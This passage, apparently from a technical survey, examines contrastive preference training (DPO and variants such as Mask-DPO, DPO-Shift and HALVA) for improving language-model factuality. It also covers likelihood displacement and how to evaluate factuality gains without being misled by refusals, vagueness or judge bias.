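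In early runs, inverting most of the data also made the models repeat themselves until they reached the length limit. Every prepared answer ended in the same format, followed by an end-of-text token, so lowering the probability of these answers also made that token less likely. Yamamoto and Kawahara therefore left the token out of the loss. They also added a penalty that applies whenever the probability of a correct rejected answer falls below its starting value.

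### Results on the 265 articles

For the test, the models answered 4,609 multiple-choice questions from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset, without access to the articles. The table gives each method's highest accuracy during training and its accuracy at the end, using the best setting for each method.

| Method | Best | End |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 56.21 | – |
| Standard DPO, all pairs | 56.53 | 56.27 |
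| Standard DPO, filtered pairs | 56.79 | 56.56 |
| SamPO | 57.32 | 57.32 |
| Style-debiased DPO | 59.17 | 57.98 |

At the highest of the three learning rates, filtering raised standard DPO's best accuracy from 52.8% to 56.5% when the judge had not seen the article, and to 55.3% when it had. But no combination of filter and learning rate clearly beat the starting model. The highest filtered result was only 0.58 points above it, which fits the argument that style differences remain after filtering.

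The table makes the advantage of style-debiased DPO look more certain than it is. Over three random seeds, its accuracy averaged 58.55% at the best point in training, with a standard deviation of 1.75. By the end of training, the average was 56.83%, and one of the three runs was less accurate than the starting model. Most of the gain therefore depends on stopping at the right time. The other methods were run with only one seed each, so the difference between SamPO and style-debiased DPO could be due to chance.

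Yamamoto and Kawahara also report that removing the inversion reduced accuracy from 59.17% to 55.82%, but the second figure comes from a run with twice the learning rate. At that rate, the version with inversion reached 56.61%, so removing it reduced accuracy by 0.79 points. A better comparison is with standard DPO on filtered pairs, which reached 56.13% at the lower rate using the same judge, three points below style-debiased DPO.

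### Results on facts that change over time

The effect was larger on AToKE, a benchmark of facts that change over time. In one of its 8,819 cases, a model has to give the footballer Brian Kidd's club as Manchester United from 1967 to 1974 and then Arsenal until 1976. Yamamoto and Kawahara first trained three models on synthetic text about the cases, then compared the two preference losses.

| Model | Rejected answers that were wrong | Before preference training | Standard DPO | Style-debiased DPO |
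|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14.8% | 0.885 | 0.738 | 0.982 |
| Qwen3-8B | 13.2% | 0.844 | 0.485 | 0.890 |
| Gemma4-E2B | 73.4% | 0.684 | 0.673 | 0.916 |

Standard DPO harmed the two models whose rejected answers were mostly correct the most, which is consistent with false negatives being the cause. Most of Gemma4's labels were right, but standard DPO still didn't improve its accuracy. In every Gemma4 pair, the rejected answer was longer than the chosen one, so differences in style are a plausible explanation.

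The results for AToKE come from a single seed. GPT-5-mini judged both the training pairs and the final answers, and no human checked its judgements. It accepted an answer that contained the right fact along with other information, as long as nothing contradicted that fact. This rule may favour long answers, and the average length of Llama's answers rose from 6 words to 272. About 18% of them exceeded 1,000 words, mostly by repeating one or two sentences. But length cannot explain the whole gain, because Gemma4's answers stayed at an average of 10 words.

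The training also introduced errors. Among the questions that asked for a new fact and specified the period, Qwen3's answer changed from right to wrong on 1,001 and from wrong to right on 725. In about 72% of the new errors, the model gave the answer to a different case. It apparently mixed up facts learned in the same training, rather than confusing one person's old and new facts.

The models recalled the target facts better but did not become more truthful in general. Style-debiased DPO reduced TruthfulQA accuracy by 2.0 to 2.6 points in all four training runs for which Yamamoto and Kawahara report it. A single drop of that size could be chance, but four suggest a small real decline. The earlier training on synthetic text had already lowered the two Llama models' accuracy by about eight or nine points.

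## How alike the two answers should be

If the two answers in a pair differ in style, the model can learn the style. Making them identical except for the error avoids this, as in "Thierry Henry was born in Paris" and "Thierry Henry was born in Montreal". But training with DPO on very similar answers can make the true answer less likely as well as the false one.

### A falling loss and a less likely true answer

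The DPO loss depends only on $\Delta$, the amount by which training has widened the gap between the two answers' log-probabilities. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and training changes the log-probabilities as follows.

| | Chosen answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability before | −20 | −21 |
| Log-probability after | −22 | −31 |
| Change | −2 | −10 |

Then $\Delta$ is $-2-(-10)$, or 8, and the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.371. But the chosen answer has also become $e^2$, or about seven, times less likely, which is called likelihood displacement. The loss would be the same if the chosen log-probability had risen by 2 and the rejected one had fallen by 6.

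The probabilities of all possible answers sum to one, so other answers must have gained what these two lost. A log-probability of −20 is a probability of about two in a billion, and the model has many other ways to state the same fact. The shift is harmless if the probability went to one of those, such as "Henry's birthplace is Paris".

The danger is clearer when the same two changes occur at a single token, right after "born in", where the model gives Paris a probability of 0.30 and Montreal 0.60. Paris drops to 0.04 and Montreal to 0.00003, while all other tokens together rise from 0.10 to 0.96. The model is still truthful if most of that 0.96 goes to "the", as in "the French capital", but if most goes to Lyon, the model will usually give a different false answer.

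### Why similar answers cause it

For the Henry pair, DPO moves the hidden state in the direction $W_{\text{Paris}} - W_{\text{Montreal}}$, the difference between the two cities' rows in the matrix that turns hidden states into raw scores. The subtraction cancels whatever the two rows have in common, and a third token's row may match the result better than the Paris row does.

A toy model with two-dimensional rows shows the effect. The first number stands for being a large, famous city and the second for being French. Paris is (2, 1), Montreal is (2, 0), Lyon is (1, 3), and every other token has a second number of 0. Paris minus Montreal is (0, 1), so each unit of movement in that direction adds 1 to the score of Paris and 3 to the score of Lyon, and leaves the scores of Montreal and the other tokens unchanged.

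| Movement of the hidden state | Paris | Montreal | Lyon | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.693 |
| One unit | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.41 | 0.644 |
| Two units | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.88 | 0.598 |

The loss falls at every step, but the model has mostly learned to name a French city. This example holds the rows of $W$ fixed, though they also change in real training.

Razin and colleagues derive the general condition for single-token answers. The chosen token loses more probability when its row is more similar to the rejected token's row, and when the rows of other likely tokens point along the difference between the two.

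They also observed the effect in real models. Each prompt contained a statement, and the model had to say in one token whether it agreed. After a round of supervised training on the chosen tokens, they ran DPO on a single prompt. The table shows the largest fall in the chosen token's probability during training, averaged over ten prompts.

| Model | Chosen over rejected | Probability of the chosen token | Tokens that gained |
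|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.96 to 0.27 | Other spellings of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | "No" over "Never" | 0.85 to 0.01 | "Yes", another form of "No" |
| Gemma-2B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 to 0.77 | Other spellings of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | "No" over "Never" | 0.65 to 0.44 | "yes", "Yeah", other forms of "No" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 to 0.03 | Other spellings of "yes" |
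| Llama-3-8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 0.98 to 0.39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never", other forms of "Sure" |

How far the chosen answer's probability falls is a poor guide to the harm. The probability of Llama's "Yes" fell almost to zero, but it moved to versions of the same word with different capitalization or a leading space. The harm occurs when the chosen and rejected tokens mean nearly the same thing. It is hard to say whether Paris and Montreal are that similar, because one makes the sentence true and the other makes it false, but they are otherwise used in much the same way. The experiment concerned agreement with statements, so we can't infer from it how often a factual pair would shift probability to a third city.

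### Scoring similarity and filtering by it

For longer answers, Razin and colleagues turn their theory into a score that can rank the pairs in a dataset before training. Let $H_w$ be the sum of the hidden states from which the model predicts each token of the chosen answer, and $H_l$ the same sum for the rejected answer. The centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES, is

$$\text{CHES} = H_w \cdot H_l - \lVert H_w \rVert^2$$

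A higher score means more similar answers and, according to the theory, more displacement. To test this, they took 512 pairs from each of five points in the ranking of a general preference dataset and trained a separate model on each subset. The chosen log-probability fell further as the score increased, and it rose with the lowest-scoring pairs. Neither the number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other nor a comparison of only the last hidden states predicted the falls. Similar wording alone is therefore not a reliable warning sign of displacement.

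They then used DPO to train two chat models to refuse unsafe requests, with pairs of the models' own answers. For over 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals. Training reduced the refusal rate on the training prompts from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. When they trained on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores, refusal rates rose instead.

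In factual training, a pair of answers that are both true or both false corresponds to a pair of refusals. The refusal result suggests leaving such pairs out, although Chaduvula and colleagues got mixed results when they removed pairs with two hallucinated answers.

Filtering by CHES discards most of the data, because keeping 15% of the pairs worked but keeping more did not. It can also introduce a preference for length. Hidden states in current models nearly always point in broadly similar directions, so a longer rejected answer raises the score. If all the states were the same unit vector, a chosen answer of 60 tokens and a rejected one of 135 would score $60 \times 135 - 60^2$, or 4,500. Swapping the two lengths would give −10,125. A filter that keeps low scores would therefore favour pairs with a longer chosen answer, so Razin and colleagues used a length-normalized version.

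The third drawback is that CHES is always exactly 0 for two answers that differ only in their last token, and these include the cleanest factual pairs. The model predicts the last token from the text before it, so both answers have the same sum of hidden states. CHES therefore can't distinguish preferring "Yes" over "No" from preferring "No" over "Never", or a safe swap of cities from a harmful one. For these pairs it is better to measure the probability of the true word during training, along with the words whose probability rises most.

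### Changing the loss

DPO-Positive, which Pal and colleagues proposed in 2024, adds a penalty when the chosen answer becomes less likely than it was under the reference model:

$$L = -\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\Delta - \lambda\max\!\left(0,\ \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi(y_w \mid x)}\right)\right]\right)$$

In the worked example, the chosen log-probability fell by 2. With $\lambda$ at 5, the penalty subtracts 10 from the $\Delta$ of 8, and the loss is 0.798 instead of 0.371. That is higher than at the start of training, so training no longer favors this outcome. However, the penalty adds another setting to tune and ties the model more closely to the exact chosen text, including any false sentences in it.

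A similar but simpler method adds ordinary next-token training on the chosen answers. Razin and colleagues found that this also prevented the drop in refusals, but filtering the pairs raised refusals further.

*DPO-Shift* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) instead multiplies the rejected answer's part of $\Delta$ by a number $f$ between 0 and 1. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the chosen and rejected log-probabilities. A small first step changes the chosen log-probability in proportion to $\lVert g_w\rVert^2 - f\,g_w\cdot g_l$ and the rejected one in proportion to $g_w\cdot g_l - f\lVert g_l\rVert^2$. The table uses the made-up values $\lVert g_w\rVert^2 = 4$, $\lVert g_l\rVert^2 = 9$ and $g_w\cdot g_l = 5$.

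| f | Change in chosen | Change in rejected | Change in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (standard DPO) | −1 | −4 | +3 |
| 0.8 | 0 | −2.2 | +2.2 |
| 0.6 | +1 | −0.4 | +1.4 |

A lower $f$ helps keep the chosen answer likely but does less to make the rejected one unlikely, so Yang, Jiang and colleagues recommend a value close to 1. The method also relies on the gradients for the two answers pointing in similar directions, which they did for 71.4% of pairs in the UltraFeedback test set. For the other pairs, a lower $f$ makes the chosen answer less likely than standard DPO would.

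When the two answers are nearly identical, DPO-Shift makes their shared text more likely. In standard DPO, the terms for a shared opening cancel, but with $f$ at 0.8, a fifth of the chosen answer's term remains. This is harmless for an opening like "Thierry Henry was born in", but two long answers may share a false claim, and training would make that more likely too.

The models that Yang, Jiang and colleagues trained with DPO-Shift scored higher on MT-Bench than models trained with standard DPO, but MT-Bench tests general conversation, so this isn't evidence about factuality. Yamamoto and Kawahara used a penalty much like DPO-Positive's when training on facts, but it was one part of a larger method.

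### Contrasting only the false sentences

A different remedy leaves the answers as they are and restricts which parts of them count. In a pair of biographies, the better one usually contains some false sentences and the worse one some true ones. *Mask-DPO* removes both from the loss:

$$\Delta_{\text{mask}} = \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{true in chosen}} \log\frac{\pi(s_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s_i)} \;-\; \sum_{j\,\in\,\text{false in rejected}} \log\frac{\pi(s_j)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s_j)}$$

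Here $s_i$ and $s_j$ are sentences, and the probability of each depends on the prompt and on all the text before it, including sentences that the mask removes. This is the effect on two short answers:

| Sentence | True? | Push in standard DPO | Push in Mask-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen: "Henry was born in Paris." | Yes | Up | Up |
| Chosen: "He won the World Cup in 1994." | No | Up | None |
| Rejected: "Henry was born in Montreal." | No | Down | Down |
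| Rejected: "He played for Arsenal." | Yes | Down | None |

The mask also helps when both answers make the same mistake. If both begin with "Henry was born in Montreal", the two copies cancel out in standard DPO's loss, so training does not directly penalize the error. Mask-DPO counts only the copy in the rejected answer and so trains the model to make that sentence less likely. However, neither answer gives the correct birthplace for the model to learn, and likelihood displacement can still occur because the loss still depends on the difference between the two answers' scores.

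Each pair consists of the sampled answers with the highest and lowest shares of true sentences, according to the ANAH-v2 labels. The experiment trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 8,046 questions and tested it on 177 others about different topics.

| Training | True sentences, judged by ANAH-v2 (%) | True claims, judged by FActScore (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.2 | 19.4 |
| DPO without the mask | 68.4 | 23.4 |
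| Mask-DPO | 77.5 | 25.6 |

This tests the mask directly, and the mask helped by both measures. One of them, ANAH-v2, also labelled the training data, so the gain of 2.1 points on FActScore is the safer estimate. By ANAH-v2's count, the model wrote 548 true sentences across the test, compared with 461 before training and 447 after DPO without the mask, so it did not improve just by saying less.

The loss of correct claims was larger on biographies, a kind of text absent from the training data. False claims per biography fell from 31.6 to 15.2, but correct ones also fell, from 16.8 to 12.2. The same starting model trained with FactTune produced 15.9 correct claims and 24.0 false ones. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the mask, because FactTune also used a different checker to choose its pairs.

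Masking the loss so that it counts only the true sentences in the chosen answers does not fix pairs whose two answers come from different sources. When the model wrote the chosen answers with a reference document and the rejected ones without it, 39.4% of its sentences were true after training, a lower share than with no training. The number of false sentences rose from 476 to 1,347. Lin and colleagues saw the same failure with retrieval-based positives.

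Mask-DPO also tests whether, once the pairs are sound, it is better to collect more topics or more questions per topic. The full training set has 2,682 topics with three questions each, and the experiment reduced it by dropping either whole topics or questions within each topic. The figures are again percentages of true sentences according to ANAH-v2.

| Questions used | Fewer topics, three questions each | All topics, fewer questions each |
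|---|---|---|
| 2,682 | 65.0 | 69.0 |
| 5,364 | 71.6 | 73.0 |
| 8,046 | 77.5 | 77.5 |

Spreading the same number of questions over more topics worked better. The difference in the second row is only 1.5 points, but two random halves of the training data differed by only about 0.5. The choice of topics also mattered. Training on the half closest to the test topics, measured by the model's own embeddings, gave 73.4%, while training on the more distant half gave 68.9%. With embeddings from other models, the difference was less than one point.

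*FactAlign* (Huang and Chen) also works at the sentence level but extends KTO, a loss that needs only single answers labelled good or bad. KTO suits data in which not every negative has a matching positive.

### Answers that diverge at one sentence

One can also build the two answers to differ in only one place, instead of masking finished answers. *HII-DPO* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) does this for image descriptions. It first removes an object from a photograph, such as the sink from a kitchen, and keeps the edited image if the model still mentions the sink in at least five of ten descriptions. The model then describes the image sentence by sentence, and an object detector checks each object it mentions. The two descriptions in a pair have the same opening, but one continues with an accurate sentence and the other with a sentence that mentions something absent.

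The shared opening cancels out, so there is no need to mask it. The two sentences also come from the same model at the same point in the text, which limits differences in style. Still, the opening should be free of errors, or training teaches the model to continue from a false statement.

The table compares methods on LLaVA-1.5-7B. The first two scores are the percentage of descriptions that contain a hallucination. TextVQA and MM-Vet measure general ability, where higher is better.

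| Method | What differs within a pair | Object HalBench | AMBER | TextVQA | MM-Vet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | 52.7 | 35.5 | 58.2 | 31.0 |
| RLAIF-V | Whole answers | 7.8 | 15.7 | 55.1 | 29.9 |
| SENTINEL | One sentence | 5.5 | 14.6 | 58.2 | 32.6 |
| HII-DPO | One sentence | 4.0 | 13.5 | 58.2 | 33.8 |
| SENTINEL with added image pairs | One sentence, or the image | 1.5 | 6.7 | 57.5 | 32.2 |

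Both sentence-level methods reduced hallucination slightly more than RLAIF-V and, unlike RLAIF-V, did not reduce general ability. This fits the idea that a narrow contrast does not affect true text, but the result is weaker evidence than the Mask-DPO comparison because the methods also used different images and checkers.

The last row supports the same conclusion. Its added pairs use one description with two images, the original kitchen as the positive and the edited one as the negative. Hallucination fell further, but every general score fell too. Yang, Guo and colleagues attribute the lower general scores to the parts of the description that are true of both images. If the description mentions a table, the loss makes "table" less likely for the edited kitchen, even though the table is still there.

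### Contrasting single words

HALVA narrows the contrast to the altered words, much as MixCL does with its swapped spans. Sarkar, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Object Hallucination via Data Augmented Contrastive Tuning*, replace objects in a correct image description with others that often appear alongside them but are not in the image. They also reverse the answers to yes-or-no questions. For a true word $y^+$ and its false replacement $y^-$, the loss is

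$$L_c = -\log\frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi(y^+ \mid x) + \pi(y^- \mid x)}$$

When a word has several tokens, the method combines their log-probabilities. A second term penalizes the model for moving away from the frozen reference model on ordinary image descriptions and answers. A later version of the paper, *Mitigating Object Hallucination in MLLMs via Data-augmented Phrase-level Alignment*, calls the method phrase-level alignment.

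Unlike DPO, this loss depends on the current probabilities and not on how far they have moved. If the model gives Paris 0.30 and Montreal 0.60, the pair's weight in the gradient is $0.60/0.90$, or 0.67. If the model gives Paris a thousand times the probability of Montreal, the weight is about 0.001. Training therefore concentrates on the errors the model is likely to make, and those pairs don't have to be selected in advance. But the loss depends only on the ratio, so it is the same at 0.03 and 0.06 as at 0.30 and 0.60, and only the second term could keep both probabilities from falling.

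| Model | Descriptions with a hallucination (%) | Objects covered (%) | F1 on yes-or-no questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 36.4 | 51.0 | 74.7 |
| HALVA-7B | 32.2 | 53.0 | 83.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 30.5 | 51.9 | 73.1 |
| HALVA-13B | 30.4 | 52.6 | 86.5 |

The 7B model hallucinated less while mentioning more of the objects in the image, so its improvement did not come from leaving things out. It also kept its scores on two tests of general ability and improved on two others. The 13B model's descriptions barely changed. The large gains on yes-or-no questions may come partly from the reversed answers in the training data, since the original model tended to answer "yes" to most questions.

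The invented errors may explain the small effect on descriptions. *Mitigating Object and Action Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs via Self-Augmented Contrastive Alignment* (2025) replaced negatives from its own model with ones that GPT-4 wrote in the style of HALVA, and the trained model hallucinated more.

### Choosing between whole answers, sentences and words

For long answers, sentence-level contrast is the best default if a checker can label sentences reliably. Mask-DPO provides the strongest support because it compares training the same model with and without the mask. The results on images agree but don't isolate the effect. Both answers should still come from the same model under the same conditions, since the mask did not prevent the damage when they didn't.

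Word-level contrast suits short answers in which one name, date or number is wrong and the true value is known. HALVA suggests that this kind of contrast does little harm to general ability, but there is no good evidence yet that it makes free text much more factual. If a third answer such as Lyon gains probability during training, a penalty like DPO-Positive's and adding that answer as a negative are both worth trying.

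Whole-answer contrast makes sense when the checker can score an answer but not locate its errors, as in FactTune. It is also the only one of the three that can penalize an answer for omitting something or going off topic. A sentence-level checker would have marked almost nothing as false in the reply about Leon Wildes that drifted into immigration law.

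## Testing whether the model became more factual

After training, a model can score higher on a factuality test because it gives more correct answers, refuses more questions, writes shorter or vaguer answers, or writes in a style that the judge rates more highly. Only the first means that it gets more facts right. The table gives a way to measure each of these changes, using the same questions before and after training.

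| Outcome | Measurement | Sign |
|---|---|---|
| More correct answers | Correct answers when the prompt forbids refusals | This number rises |
| More refusals | Separate counts of right, wrong and refused answers | Refusals rise, but the number above stays level |
| Shorter or vaguer answers | Correct claims per answer, and how many facts from a fixed list it states | Precision rises while these fall |
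| A style the judge favours | A second judge's grades for the bare claims, plus a human check | The gain shrinks or disappears |

### One test, several rankings

Suppose a model answers 500 of 1,000 short questions correctly, gets 400 wrong and refuses 100. After training, it answers 350 correctly, gets 150 wrong and refuses 500.

| Score | Before | After | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (right, out of all questions) | 50.0% | 35.0% | Before |
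| Precision (right, out of questions attempted) | 55.6% | 70.0% | After |
| F-score (harmonic mean of accuracy and precision) | 52.6% | 46.7% | Before |
| Hallucination rate (wrong, out of wrong and refused) | 80.0% | 23.1% | After |
| Points, with +1 for right and −1 for wrong | 100 | 200 | After |
| Points, with +1 for right and −3 for wrong | −700 | −100 | After |

With a penalty of $k$ points per error, the untrained model scores $500-400k$ and the trained model scores $350-150k$. These totals are equal when $k$ is 0.6, and the trained model scores higher only when $k$ is larger.

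*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proposes setting the penalty from the confidence $t$ that the model should have before answering. A right answer earns 1 point, a refusal earns 0, and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$. As with the rewards that Kang and colleagues used, answering then scores better on average than refusing only when the model's chance of being right is above a threshold, here $t$. A penalty of 0.6 corresponds to a $t$ of 0.375. At a $t$ of 0.75 the penalty is 3 (the paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3). Both versions of the model then score below zero, so a model that refused every question would beat them. A model scores below zero whenever its precision is lower than $t$.

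Accuracy corresponds to a $t$ of zero, so any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than a refusal. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, to be given only if known, and got three different wrong dates. Even a random date would be right about once in 365 tries, while a refusal scores zero. They also examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gives partial credit at most. On tests like these, a model that has learned to refuse when unsure will score worse than before.

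The counts alone aren't enough to tell whether the trained model can answer fewer questions correctly. One way to find out is to tell the model, before and after training, to make its best guess on every question. If it gets about the same number right both times, training has changed only when it refuses. This test would be worth running for LLaMA on TriviaQA, where Li and colleagues' gain over prompting came entirely from refusals.

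Comparing the trained model with an untrained model that refuses equally often also helps. If the untrained model withheld 400 of its 900 answers at random, it would keep about 278 right answers and 222 wrong ones. The trained model keeps 350 right and 150 wrong, so its refusals fall mainly on questions it would have got wrong. A harder comparison withholds the 400 answers in which the untrained model has the least confidence. If that also leaves about 350 right answers, a confidence cut-off works as well as the training.

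Refusals can contain errors. *PhantomBench* (2026), which tests models with questions about things that don't exist, includes a manual check of 64 responses counted as abstentions, 11 of which contained false claims about related subjects. A checker should therefore read the whole response, even when it begins with "I don't know".

### Short-answer benchmarks

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* is one current benchmark that reports errors and refusals separately. Its net score is the percentage of questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered wrongly. On 1 November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 54, followed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%.

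Fable's published accuracy and net score imply that it answered about 22% of the questions wrongly. Carbon's published hallucination rate of 11% and its net score imply that it answered about 59% correctly and 5% wrongly. The two models differ in the same way as the two versions in the worked example. Fable answers more questions correctly but also makes more than four times as many errors, so Carbon scores higher once the penalty for an error exceeds about half a point.

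The hallucination rate is a poor target by itself. In the September 2026 results for the previous version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, 1%. It probably refuses to answer almost every question it doesn't know, which for a model with only a billion parameters is most of the test. Accuracy alone doesn't show how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of abstaining. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each described 38.8% of the subjects correctly, but Llama hallucinated on 30.0% and Gemma on 58.7%, because Llama abstained more often.

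*SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) is a smaller alternative. It removes wrong labels and repeated questions from OpenAI's SimpleQA, balances the topics, and keeps 1,000 questions. The usual score is the F-score, which still rewards some guessing. With $C$ right answers and $A$ attempts on $N$ questions, it equals $2C/(N+A)$, so one more attempt raises it on average whenever the chance of being right exceeds half the current score. For the untrained model in the worked example, that means guessing at any confidence above 26% raises the expected score. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on an Arabic-centred model, gives both the F-score and one minus the hallucination rate, which makes such guessing visible.

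Many of these questions concern obscure facts, so a small model may know too few answers for a change to show. It helps to add easier questions and to group all the questions by how often the model answered them correctly before fine-tuning. Higher accuracy on questions it sometimes got right suggests better recall, while improvement on questions it never got right is a reason to check whether the answers were in the training data.

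TruthfulQA, which many of the experiments on contrastive training use, is less suitable as the main test. *KoSimpleQA* (2025) criticizes benchmarks of this type because strong models already score near the top and because multiple choice allows guessing and elimination but does not let the model decline to answer. High scores are hardly a problem for the small models in these experiments, many of which score below 60%, but the multiple-choice format affects them all. Scoring by log-probability is also risky because a model that has learned to prefer short answers may rank the options differently even if its factual knowledge has not changed. TruthfulQA is still useful for its original purpose, testing whether a model prefers popular falsehoods, if it is used alongside a test of written answers.

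### Long answers and the amount of detail

Suppose a biography contains 20 correct claims and 10 false ones before training, and 8 correct and 1 false afterwards. Precision rises from 67% to 89%, but the biography now gives the reader fewer than half as many correct claims. Whether that is better depends on the reader, so a test should report the number of both correct and false claims.

In *Factuality on Demand*, Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a model to make this trade on request. The prompt contains a request for a biography and a target, such as 90% confidence. The answer meets the target if Wikipedia supports at least that share of its claims. To make training data, they generated biographies with Mistral-7B and used GPT-4 to split them into single claims. They scored each claim by the probability Mistral gave to "True" when prompted to judge whether the claim was true or false.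 They removed the lowest-scoring claims until the rest met the target, then used GPT-4 to merge the remaining claims into a paragraph. They trained the model on 3,302 such examples with ordinary supervised training. The table shows the percentage of biographies of 183 new people that met each target.

| Method | 80% correct | 90% correct | 100% correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No target in the prompt | 15.9 | 5.5 | 0.0 |
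| Target in the prompt, no training | 14.8 | 3.8 | 0.0 |
| Target in the prompt, after training | 18.7 | 12.6 | 23.6 |

The gain at 80% is about five biographies and could be chance. At 100%, the number rose from none to about 43, which is a clear change in behaviour. Oddly, the strictest target was met more often than the easier ones, and shorter answers are a plausible reason. If each claim independently has a 90% chance of being right, a biography with five claims is entirely correct 59% of the time, and one with twenty claims only 12% of the time.

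Gong and colleagues therefore also plotted the number of claims against precision. At most levels of precision, the trained model made somewhat more claims than the untrained model with the same prompt, though they say the gap is not large. They define informativeness in one place as supported claims relative to length and in another as all claims, true or false. Under the second definition, a model could score higher by adding false claims. This matters little when comparing answers of equal precision, because the answer with more claims also has more correct ones, but a single overall figure should count only correct claims.

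The experiment covers one small model and one kind of text, but the same kind of plot is suitable for evaluating contrastive training. If deleting the least certain claims from the original model's output gives the same precision and leaves as many correct claims, training on the pairs has added little.

Counting correct claims doesn't detect vagueness. "Thierry Henry was born in France in the 1970s" contains as many correct claims as "Thierry Henry was born in Les Ulis in 1977". One remedy is to choose perhaps ten facts per subject before training, such as a footballer's year of birth and main clubs, and count how many each answer states exactly. The list will leave out things that a good answer might include, but the omissions are the same for the model before and after fine-tuning.

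### Judges that reward style

Kalai and colleagues note that benchmarks graded by language models may sometimes mark a wrong but confident answer as correct. Even a low rate of such mistakes can distort a comparison if training changes the style of the answers. Suppose a model answers 400 of 1,000 questions wrong both before and after training. If the judge accepts 5% of the wrong answers before training and 15% after, because the new ones sound more authoritative, the measured accuracy rises by four points.

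The final judge should at least be a different model from the one that labelled the training pairs. In F-DPO, GPT-4o-mini both labelled the pairs and judged the results. *Thomson* (2026), a report on a family of models, describes a faithfulness test that combines three judges from different developers: Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Several judges can still share a weakness, so a person should check a sample of the answers without knowing which version of the model wrote each one.

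Researchers can also measure the judge's bias toward a style directly. They can take a few hundred answers known to be false, write two versions of each with the same claims, one in the model's style before training and one in its style after, and compare how often the judge accepts each version. For short answers such as names and dates, a program that compares the answer with a list of accepted spellings avoids most of this bias.

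### Controls that isolate the pairs

A gain over the model before fine-tuning combines the effect of the pairs with that of extra training on similar prompts. Three further training runs help to separate these effects. Each run should use the same prompts and number of updates as the full method, and be tuned with as much effort.

| Control run | What it means if the full method does better |
|---|---|
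| Next-token training on the same positives, without negatives | Contrasting them with negatives helped |
| The same loss and positives, with random negatives | The choice of negatives helped |
| The same loss on pairs that make the same true claims and differ only in style | The model learned more than the style |

In the style-only pairs, the chosen answer should have the style of the real positives and the rejected answer the style of the real negatives. Suppose accuracy is 40% before training, 45% with positives alone, 46% with random negatives, 44% with style-only pairs and 48% with the full method. The full method then gains eight points, but only two come from selecting the negatives instead of using random ones, and style alone can produce four. These effects overlap, so they can't be added to get the total. The full method often gains little over positives alone, as in the code experiment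 by Erfanian and colleagues.

Measuring differences this small requires repeated runs. The *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025) gives results for seven model settings, each run four times on just over 100 obscure factual questions. Even without retraining, the percentage of correct answers had a standard deviation of 2.1 to 6.1 points across runs. Training with different random seeds adds further variation, so each control needs several seeds too.

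Comparing the original and fine-tuned models question by question uses the data better than comparing only their overall accuracy. If 60 of 1,000 answers change from wrong to right and 40 change from right to wrong, accuracy rises by two percentage points. If training had no effect on accuracy, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 6% of the time.

Using the test questions to choose the best checkpoint (a copy of the model saved during training) also inflates the result. On 1,000 questions, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 1.6 points. The best of ten equally good checkpoints would score about 2.4 points too high on average if their errors were independent. Real checkpoints share most of their answers, so the inflation is usually smaller, but it can still exceed the effect of the negatives. Researchers should therefore choose the checkpoint, $\beta$ and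 any refusal threshold on separate questions, about different people and topics, before running the final test.

### New topics and question forms

A model trained to write more factual biographies may not answer other questions more factually. In *Beyond Under-Alignment*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained two chat models, each on about 2,750 pairs of biographies ranked by FActScore. They then tested the models on four kinds of prompt: biographies of 44 other people, 100 requests for explanations on open-ended topics, 946 short questions, and 986 questions with a false premise, such as why Einstein won the 1922 Nobel Prize in Physics (he won the 1921 prize).

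They also tried adding 2,063 "atomic" pairs. To make these, they split the biographies into single facts and asked the model several times whether each was true. When its answers differed, the right one became the chosen response and the wrong one the rejected response. As a control, they replaced the atomic pairs with right and wrong answers to trivia questions about the people in the training data. The table shows the results with DPO, with the percentage of supported claims in the first two columns and accuracy in the last two.

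| Model and training pairs | Biographies | Open-ended | False premise | Short questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B, untrained | 82.1 | 60.4 | 23.0 | 68.1 |
| Biographies | 87.4 | 62.4 | 36.2 | 65.1 |
| Biographies and trivia | 87.5 | 64.7 | 29.2 | 71.6 |
| Biographies and atomic | 88.1 | 63.7 | 39.0 | 69.6 |
| LLaMA-3-8B, untrained | 86.4 | 69.1 | 82.9 | 74.3 |
| Biographies | 91.9 | 72.3 | 56.0 | 70.2 |
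| Biographies and trivia | 91.8 | 71.7 | 50.2 | 77.9 |
| Biographies and atomic | 90.7 | 69.5 | 67.3 | 77.3 |

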